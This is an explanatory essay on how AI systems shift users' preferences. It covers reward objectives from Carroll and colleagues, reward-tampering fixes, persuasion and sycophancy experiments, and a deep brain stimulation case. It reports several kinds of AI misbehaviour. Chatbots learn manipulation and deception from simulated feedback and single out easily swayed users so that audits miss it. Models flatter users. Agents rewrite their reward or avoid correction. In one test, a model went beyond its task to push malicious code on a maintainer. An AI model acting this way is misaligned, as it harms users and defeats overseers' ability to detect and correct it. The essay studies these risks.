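| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at that step without the AI | How the change came about | Leave him alone (30 against −300) |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | How the change came about | Leave him alone (30) |
| Myopic | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | None | Leave him alone (10 against −100) |
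| Privileged | One version of Bob that the designer picks | Reflection, or a standard of welfare | Depends on the version |
| Unanimity | Every Bob the AI could produce, each with a veto | A share for every self | Leave him alone |

Real-time scoring gives each self a smaller share than Pettigrew's averaging does, because each self scores only the steps it lives through rather than the whole life. Final scoring restricts the AI least. Even when the AI plans only one step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, because the Bob who judges the first video has already watched it.

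Some of these objectives are close to what companies already use. When a recommender system is trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks, each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, so Carroll and colleagues liken this to real-time scoring. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings that people give after reading an answer. This resembles final scoring if each word counts as a step, because the answer can sway readers before they rate it, and myopic scoring if each whole answer counts as a step. These comparisons rest on strong simplifying assumptions, for instance that the system can tell a user's cognitive state.

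### The same numbers with a different story

Most of the objectives treat Bob well, so one might rule out the two that don't. Carroll and colleagues test this idea with an example that has the same numbers but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

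Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so any objective that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. An AI with such an objective would either protect Bob and leave Diana on the couch, or get Diana moving and turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues don't insist on this, since Diana may really want some peace, but anyone who does want it can't get it from a single formula of this kind.

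One could object that the model leaves out a relevant fact. We distrust Bob's new preferences because he got them from misleading videos, while Diana got hers from going for a run. This objection is fair, and it favors judging a change by how it came about. But the designer would then have to include the relevant difference in every case, and an assistant that talks to people about their politics, hobbies and health will meet far more cases than anyone can label in advance.

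A defender of real-time scoring might accept the result about Bob. If being a conspiracy theorist really gives him so many good moments, perhaps the AI should make him one. This argument assumes that we can add the original Bob's scores to those of the conspiracy theorist he becomes. It also gives both Bobs a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could report −1,000 instead of −100 so that influencing him no longer raises the total, and the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response.

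Real-time scoring can reward an AI for acting against a preference that both selves share. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, the person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Three steps of inaction total 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self scores both options higher.

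### Why scoring by initial preferences still fails

Bob's case seems to favor the earlier self, since initial scoring gives the AI no credit for satisfying preferences it has produced.

But what the AI does then depends on the preferences the person starts with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI's best plan is to show him conspiracies at every step. If he comes to doubt them by chance, the AI should pull him back in, even though Bob now scores this at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again every few months may not help, because after months of watching conspiracy videos he will ask for more of them.

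An AI can also lock someone into their current preferences by keeping new experiences away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup together by putting onions in pots, then plating and delivering the soup. The person starts out enjoying only the deliveries, but each onion they handle makes them like onions more. A robot that serves their initial preferences has a reason to keep them away from the onions, even when carrying one across the kitchen would help them both, so they never find out that they might enjoy it. A robot using real-time scoring has the opposite incentive. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who likes onions has more to enjoy, and the robot has a reason to block the plates until the person learns to like onions.

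Initial scoring may require the AI to change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. The assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there, according to his initial preferences, even though he would no longer hold those preferences and would score each further step at −10.

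Someone who sides with the earlier self could reply that Derek knew poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. That is a reason to help him start, but a much weaker reason to keep pushing him once he has tried being a poet and rejects it. Real-time scoring avoids this problem because Derek's misery as a poet counts against the plan, but an AI following the same rule turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

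Natural-shifts scoring still rewards the AI for pushing Derek into poetry and for delaying Bob's recovery from conspiracy theories, although it looks like an improvement because it lets their standards develop as they would have without the AI. Left to himself, Derek would go on dreaming of poetry, so pushing him into it scores well. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would recover after one step in which the AI did nothing. The AI therefore scores highest by showing him one last batch of conspiracies, for 100, and then leaving him alone for two steps at 10 each, because the first step is scored by the standards he holds before he recovers.

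Privileged scoring has a similar weakness, because choosing a good standard to judge by doesn't ensure that the person will still hold it afterwards. If a designer chose Derek's ambition as his true preference, Derek would again end up an unhappy poet.

### Earlier attempts to remove the incentive

Scoring by the preferences someone already has comes from research on AI systems that interfere with their own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, while visiting certain other squares lets the agent rewrite the reward function. An ordinary agent rewrites it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

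Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that an agent should judge future events by its current reward function. The effect depends on whether the agent takes future changes to that function into account. An agent that expects a new reward function to alter its later behaviour will protect the current one, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its current function has no reason to avoid correction. It visits the user when its route takes it there, and ends up collecting diamonds.

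The second kind of agent is easier to correct, but that doesn't protect it when the user changes. The rock-collecting agent had one right answer to learn, because the user in the game wanted diamonds throughout.

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues defined two properties that learning should have when an agent learns its reward function as it acts. Learning is unriggable if the agent's actions don't change the reward function it should expect to learn, on average. It is uninfluenceable if the agent is learning about facts that its actions don't affect. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. A robot that asks Harriet whether she likes expensive hotels, and treats her answer as evidence of a taste she already has, gains nothing by coaching her to say yes.

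Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such learning. In one, the agent treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact and everything the user does as evidence about it. The designer must then specify how the user's behavior relates to that function, including how the user would behave if the agent had manipulated them. In the other, the agent serves the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. This needs less guesswork about the user, but the agent may ignore a real change of mind that wouldn't have happened under the safe policy. For example, if Alice changes her diet after her assistant explains a blood test, the assistant could keep serving the preferences she would have had without the explanation.

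Both methods still give the agent an incentive to gather information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The larger difficulty in Alice's case is that uninfluenceable learning requires a fact for the assistant to learn. That fact could be what she wanted in January or what she would want now if the assistant had left her alone, and the dispute is over which of these it should learn.

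In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives. The designer marks part of the world as delicate, such as a user's political opinions, and the AI gets no credit for reward it earns by changing that part. A news feed might then get credit for showing someone an article they like, but none for first making them easier to please. The AI has no reason to change the user's opinions on purpose, but it has no reason to avoid changing them by accident either. Farquhar and colleagues hoped that accidental changes would be mild where the delicate part is stable, meaning hard to disturb unintentionally. Carroll and colleagues note that Farquhar's own simulated recommender system lacked this stability, so they count accidental changes as influence too.

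### Planning less far ahead, or further

The AI needed two more steps to benefit from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so a simpler fix may be to have it plan only one step ahead. Such an AI can't plan to persuade someone over many steps, and the rewards of persuading someone quickly come too late to count in its plan.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the danger of long horizons, for cases with two reward functions where nothing happens by chance and the person can't change back. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, then over a long enough horizon, every best policy under real-time scoring changes the person. This is because the AI loses reward once, when it makes the change, but keeps gaining afterwards. If the change loses it 1,000 points and then earns it one extra point per step,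 the AI makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

Short horizons also cause problems, because they leave out delayed harms. Suppose a reader who trusts a news feed scores a clickbait story at 3 and an ordinary one at 2. After the clickbait, the reader feels cheated and scores the next story at 0, whatever it is. A feed that maximizes only the next score picks clickbait. A feed that maximizes the total over two stories begins with ordinary news, which keeps the reader's trust and leads to a total of at least 4, compared with 3 for starting with clickbait. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows an example from Carroll and colleagues, who mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

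Initial scoring does no better here. The trusting reader gives every clickbait story a 3, so an AI serving those initial preferences would keep showing clickbait long after the reader had lost that trust.

Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait may also let the feed learn slower strategies, such as building a habit that the user can't easily break. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is safe in general. It also isn't always clear how far ahead a system plans. A feed that picks each video by the predicted length of the whole viewing session seems to make one choice at a time, but it will approach the policy that long-range planning would have found if its predictions are accurate enough and the company keeps retraining it on the results of its own choices.

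In *MONA* (2025), the AI looks only one step ahead, but part of its reward is the approval of an overseer who considers where that step may lead. The paper proves that such an AI has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have an incentive to control all of them. This would rule out soothing Alice over several months to collect her good ratings at the end. But the AI still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval at the current step, and flattery can work within a single step. If Alice is the overseer, each small act of soothing may win her approval on its own. If somebody else is the overseer, approval depends on that person's view of what is good for Alice.

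### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective of their own that doesn't try to prevent influence. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self that the AI could produce scores it at least as highly as inaction:

Total(policy; θ) ≥ Total(inaction; θ) for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. The paper calls this full objective ParetoUD, and the table above lists it as unanimity. It never adds one self's score to another's, so it doesn't matter whether the selves use the same scale, and no self can win by exaggerating.

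The objective works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is better, but all three prefer either career to staying undecided. The AI may therefore encourage Taylor towards one of them, but it has no basis for choosing which. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether some fair way of dividing the gains could settle the choice.

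Most choices between selves aren't like this. A single conspiracy video leaves Bob's original self 110 points worse off than inaction would, so that self vetoes it. Diana's tired self vetoes every nudge. The objective would also block the government's push in Pettigrew's example of the grateful parent, although Pettigrew's averaging allows it. Blocking seems the better answer for a covert push. But the same veto would stop a drug treatment that an addict resists now and would be deeply thankful for later. Kanwal and Tran expect that in real settings an AI following the objective would often do nothing.

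The problem gets worse as AI systems become more capable, because every self the AI could produce has a veto, including selves it never produces. Suppose a more persuasive AI could also turn Taylor into someone who despises ambition and would rather stay stuck. That possible Taylor could veto both careers, so the AI's greater power to change people would leave it with fewer permitted ways to help them. Denying a veto to selves that only manipulation could produce would require judging which kinds of influence are legitimate, and the objective was meant to avoid that judgement.

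Unanimity also isn't neutral between the selves. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, inaction returns him to his original preferences, and he rates three steps of inaction at −300. The rule still permits inaction, because it compares each policy only with inaction, and inaction can't be worse than itself. The rule therefore favors whichever self would have emerged without the AI, even if that self is developing an addiction.

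### What the model leaves out

In the model, people can score actions and their results, but they can't directly score being changed, because the reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) includes the person's cognitive state before the step but not after it. Suppose a film about farming turns half its viewers into vegetarians. Alice would happily watch it, but she doesn't want an assistant to choose it for her because it might change her diet. She can give a low score to being shown the film, but she can't limit that score to the showings that change her unless the designer records her preferences as part of the world. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one cognitive state to another, which would help express views about autonomy and legitimate influence. The limits on influence that Kanwal and Tran propose serve a similar purpose but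 are separate from the reward function.

The model also leaves out selves that no policy can produce, such as Yudkowsky's fully informed person. A designer can still pick that person's preferences as the privileged ones, but would have to guess what they are.

Even for selves that Alice could become, an AI would have to learn how each self would score the AI's actions and what would turn Alice into that self. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from many people in different states, assuming that two people in the same state will change in the same way. Like testimony from parents, data from these people helps only if they resemble Alice in the ways that matter.

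A more recent survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), treats change over time as a challenge that affects the rest of alignment. It describes a 2024 proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge an AI by how satisfied the people affected are over a whole course of events, because no one can tell from a single answer whether everyone has had a turn. This approach could also let Alice's selves take turns, but someone would still have to decide which selves get one.

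*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates a user whose surroundings suddenly change. An AI with a fixed pull towards the user's old values holds the user to a "historical anchor" and makes it harder for them to adapt. Weakening that pull during the transition frees the user to adapt, and letting the AI learn faster during that time helps it keep up with their new values. This is a sensible answer to lock-in when the world has changed the person. But if the assistant itself changed Alice, weakening the pull towards her old values and quickly learning her new ones would complete the change it started. To tell the two situations apart, the assistant would need to know how much of the change it caused.

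## How far AI systems already change people, and whether they learn to

Alice's assistant could soothe her out of caring about her health only because it had enough influence over her and its training rewarded it for using that influence. Researchers have tested real systems for both conditions. They know a good deal about how far one conversation can change someone's opinion of a policy, less about whether an AI learns to change people without being asked, and very little about whether it can change a person's lasting values.

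### A quarter of an hour with a persuasive AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of AI persuasion so far. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was an AI or a person. A typical discussion lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change in ratings that the arguments didn't cause.

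The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament, and four were world champions. They chose which proposals to argue for, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
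| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | An instruction to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

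The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

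This is a problem for anyone who judges a change by how it came about. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons that they can inspect and reject. A participant could in principle inspect all 37 claims, but not in 14 minutes. An AI can technically meet that standard while giving people far more reasons than they have time to check.

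Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but an assistant like Alice's talks with her again the next day. The researchers leave it to later work to find out whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

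These experiments measured attitudes to policies, which can change while a person's values stay the same. If an AI convinces someone that a proposal would shorten hospital waiting times, she may support it because she has always wanted shorter waits. The 13-point shift could come entirely from such changes in belief, so it is strong evidence that an AI can change people's support for policies but weak evidence that it can change their values.

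The researchers also measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants could donate from a new bonus, neither group gave detectably more than people who had talked about something else.

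An AI that is good at changing opinions isn't necessarily good at changing what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could get people to act, but that its effects on attitudes and on actions could be uncorrelated. Information-dense conversations, which work well on opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

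### Elections, and eight weeks of covert persuasion

AI can also change voters' views of candidates, which are often firmer than their views of policies. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of the campaign advertisements tested in the two previous elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

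*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

An AI may be able to weaken people's views more easily than it can strengthen them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether an AI could do either to people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident.

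In all these studies, participants had a conversation that researchers had arranged. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

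Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

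That conclusion seems right for most political topics. Economic policy probably doesn't come up often when someone is asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, so the covert chatbot may have had few chances to discuss it. The conclusion applies less clearly to Alice, who brought up food with her assistant every day. Her assistant also had an easier task, because it encouraged a craving she already had, while the covert chatbot had to argue people out of an opinion. Even a small effect can matter if enough people use the chatbot. With ten million users, a shift of 1 percentage point would change about 100,000 answers.

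Sceptics point out that nobody has seen large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should expect to see it working by now, and finds no evidence that it is. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult, partly because most people will keep reading little political news. Both arguments are good reasons to doubt that AI is about to swing elections. They apply less well to an assistant that people choose to consult about their health, money and relationships, because it already has their attention.

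By far the largest effects in these results came from open argument, so hidden influence may not be the most dangerous kind, and a rule against covert persuasion would not prevent these effects. Openness does help somewhat. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had a chatbot argue for policies with 1,500 people in Britain and varied only what participants learned about it. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive.

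None of these teams reports as a main result whether participants endorsed having been persuaded. The closest evidence comes from *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a human or a chatbot had contacted them for a campaign they disagreed with. They judged the outreach more harshly when it aimed to change their minds, and also when it came from an AI. Someone who thinks an AI should serve the preferences a person held before being changed would count these objections. But people who had actually been persuaded might feel differently, and the philosophical dispute is partly about whether that would matter.

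### Advice, writing help and companionship

Most people ask AI for advice rather than debate policy with it, and advice can change what someone does while leaving her beliefs much the same. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their spending. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their understanding of the economy, and how uncertain they felt about it, largely unchanged.

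Such advice looks more like Alice's case than a debate does, because the person asks for help and then acts on it. Many people also want this influence. Someone who wants to save money but doesn't know how may be glad of the advice both before and after getting it, like the heart patient whose doctor texts him about his pills. But if people often come to like what they already do, as Franklin and colleagues argue, advice about behaviour may eventually change their preferences too. An experiment with a single short conversation can't show whether this happens.

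An AI writing assistant can change people's opinions through the text it suggests, without giving them any advice. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey immediately afterwards. The experiment doesn't show how long the change in opinion lasted.

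The worry about companion chatbots is that people will come to want the chatbot's company more and other people's less. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI reported a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not how long people spent on it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Loneliness and dependence also aren't values. A person can feel dependent on a chatbot and wish she weren't, like Frankfurt's unwilling drug addict.

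Nearly all of this research concerns opinions, spending or feelings over days or months. In Kanwal and Tran's layers of preference, these lie close to the short-term wants and practical goals at the top. Few studies cover identity and abstract values. These change slowly in ordinary life, so an eight-week study would probably miss a change in them even if an AI were causing it.

### What AI systems learned from simulated users

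In most of the political experiments, researchers instructed the AI to change people's minds. Even a very persuasive AI might be harmless if it only did this when told to, so it also matters whether training can teach an AI to do it without instructions. Researchers first studied that question with simulated people.

Two years before publishing the model with Bob and Diana, Carroll found with other colleagues that recommender systems trained to keep simulated users engaged over the long run could learn to shift those users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Penalising the systems for moving tastes away from a safer baseline reduced the problem. The work confirmed in a working program that an incentive to influence users can shape what a system learns. But the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed, so it didn't show that AI systems can change real people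 in the same way.

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language-model chatbots on feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to win good feedback through manipulation and deception. When only a small share of the users were easy to influence, a chatbot could learn to pick them out and treat everyone else normally, so a company that tested it on a random sample of users might see nothing wrong. Some attempts to prevent the manipulation worked, while others made it subtler.

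A milder version of this happened in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had unintentionally made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The episode is some of the clearest evidence that ratings can push a widely used system towards telling people what they want to hear, although it doesn't show how much the update changed anyone.

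### Flattery that people prefer

AI researchers call this tendency to agree with users and flatter them sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people.

In one study, researchers gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice. The models approved of what the user had done 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. When the forum had decided against the writer, the models still sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

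Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Participants got either a flattering answer about a conflict or one that disapproved of what they had done. The figures below compare the flattered participants with the criticized ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
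| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like answer | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with an answer supposedly from a human or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| A real conflict of their own, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery. A warm tone made no difference, and neither did believing that the answer came from an AI, although people who believed this trusted it less. A label saying that an AI wrote something therefore seems to offer little protection. A warning about its purpose might do more, as it did with the persuasive chatbot in Britain.

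Participants rated flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and, in two of the experiments, were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". If a company trains its model on ratings like these, or on how often people return, it rewards answers that distort people's view of their own conduct.

How much flattery worsens people's judgement is uncertain. The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, because participants often read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from flattery making them surer. That fits the finding that AI weakens political views more easily than it strengthens them, though opinions about housing policy are quite different from opinions about a quarrel with a friend. The evidence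 that flattery distorted people's judgement is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where forum users had already voted on who was in the wrong, than for the live chats, where nobody knew.

Cheng and colleagues measured how people judged their own behaviour and what they intended to do next, not their lasting values. A man who decides that he owes his brother no apology may care about his family as much as ever. Still, the results bear directly on the view that gives authority to the later self, because participants rated the AI just after it had influenced them, and they gave higher ratings to the AI that had given worse advice.

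An AI can also earn good ratings by misleading people about facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could move their beliefs substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who heard the case against.

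A later correction reversed the effect on these beliefs. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Neither remedy would have helped Alice if her assistant had soothed her without lying.

### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can measure the effects of flattery, but not how often people encounter it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used AI classifiers to flag conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, lead them to hand over value judgements to the AI, or lead them to let the AI make decisions that ought to express their own values.

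Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried this risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were concentrated in personal matters, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

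The AI mainly confirmed what the user already suspected, for example that relatives were spying on them, and the user built on each confirmation. It seldom invented things itself. In conversations about values, people asked the AI whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was treating them badly, and it gave a verdict instead of helping them work out what they thought.

Flattery of this kind entrenches people's views more than it changes them. Alice's assistant moved her away from what she had wanted, but an AI that confirms a person's every suspicion keeps them where they are or takes them further in the same direction. An objective based on a person's initial preferences would not prevent this, and Carroll and colleagues' examples of lock-in suggest it could make the problem worse. Memory may also contribute. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See*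 (2026) describes research with 38 people in which chatbots that remembered their users flattered them more and reflected their political views back to them. Another study examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 people. ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of them without an explicit instruction from the user.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had actually been affected. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,100 and of actions that didn't reflect the person's values in about one in 5,600, but no confirmed case of distorted value judgements. Their method could only detect effects that people revealed in the same conversation, so it would have missed someone whose values had drifted over a year.

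Users who had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives often regretted it immediately, and some said the words hadn't been their own. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, even after ending relationships or losing money. An AI that relied on people's later judgement would therefore get negative feedback for the messages but positive feedback for the conspiracy theories.

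Users' ratings had the same flaw. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. In the invented figures for Alice, a skilful assistant was thanked only slightly more often after a good change than after a bad one. These ratings suggest that approval could be an even worse guide, and be more common where there is more to worry about. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the riskier ones higher scores and didn't reliably discourage them.

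People may like to defer, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks an AI to write a difficult message may have decided, after some thought, that she would rather not write it herself. If so, her thumbs-up expresses a considered preference, and overriding it would be paternalistic. This explanation seems plausible for many of the messages, but not for the ones people regretted at once, and it can't explain why someone would want to believe falsely that they are being followed. A thumbs-up is the same in all these cases, so a system trained on it would learn to encourage all of them.

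The evidence is strongest for the separate parts of the process: people reward flattery, flattery affects their judgement, and models trained on rewards from simulated users learn to exploit those users. It doesn't prove that training made Claude or any other model influence people in these ways. Risky conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, and the people leaving feedback may have changed. Models may also pick up flattery from the human writing they learn from, which contains plenty of it.

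An AI can also try to influence someone simply because that person is in its way. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which a model was supposed to solve a cybersecurity problem. The model went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It gained nothing from pleasing the maintainer. Scoring an AI by the right version of a person's preferences would not protect people whose preferences aren't in its objective.

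An experiment closer to Alice's case would last a year or more and measure what people care about as well as what they think. Researchers would ask participants at the start which changes they would welcome, then randomly assign each person an assistant trained with or without user ratings. At the end, the researchers would explain what each assistant had been trained to do and ask participants whether they endorsed how they had changed. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, and knowing what to look out for might weaken the influence the researchers wanted to measure.

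## What deep brain stimulation shows about conflicting selves

Doctors can sometimes come close to bringing back the person a patient was before deep brain stimulation (DBS). They switch off the current, wait, and ask the same question again. If Alice's assistant soothes her until she stops caring about her health, nobody can bring back the woman who made the first request and ask what she thinks.

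In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon implants electrodes deep in the patient's brain and connects them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest. Doctors mostly use DBS for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease when other treatments aren't working well enough, and they are also trying it for severe psychiatric illness. Exactly how DBS works is unclear. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes one hypothesis, that the current inhibits the neurons around each electrode much as damaging them would, but only while it flows. Some effects take up to a few hours to fade after the current stops.

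This comes close to a controlled test of how a change in the brain affects what someone wants. The patient has the same history and faces the same decision both times, and the main difference is the current. The test is imperfect because the electrodes leave scars and the patient remembers the first answer when giving the second.

### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes the best-known case, a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure involved in movement. Three years after the operation, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help.

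When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting left him both lucid and mobile. He could live in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself fairly well.

His doctors judged him competent when he was not being stimulated, so they asked him to choose then. He chose stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

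### What made the lucid answer count

The doctors needed an answer from someone with decision-making capacity, and he had it only without stimulation. In England and Wales, for example, a patient legally has capacity if he can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. This test doesn't depend on which version of the man came first or was more truly himself. The lucid man also wasn't simply his earlier self, since he had lived through three years of stimulation and an episode of mania.

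When he chose, he could feel the drawbacks of only one option. He was lying helpless in bed, as he would have been in the nursing home, but the mania and the debts were memories by then, and he may have remembered the mania as more bearable than it was. This is a better objection than saying he wasn't free to choose because almost anyone that helpless would want the current back. His helplessness was a real drawback of the nursing home, so wanting to escape it doesn't show that he wasn't free.

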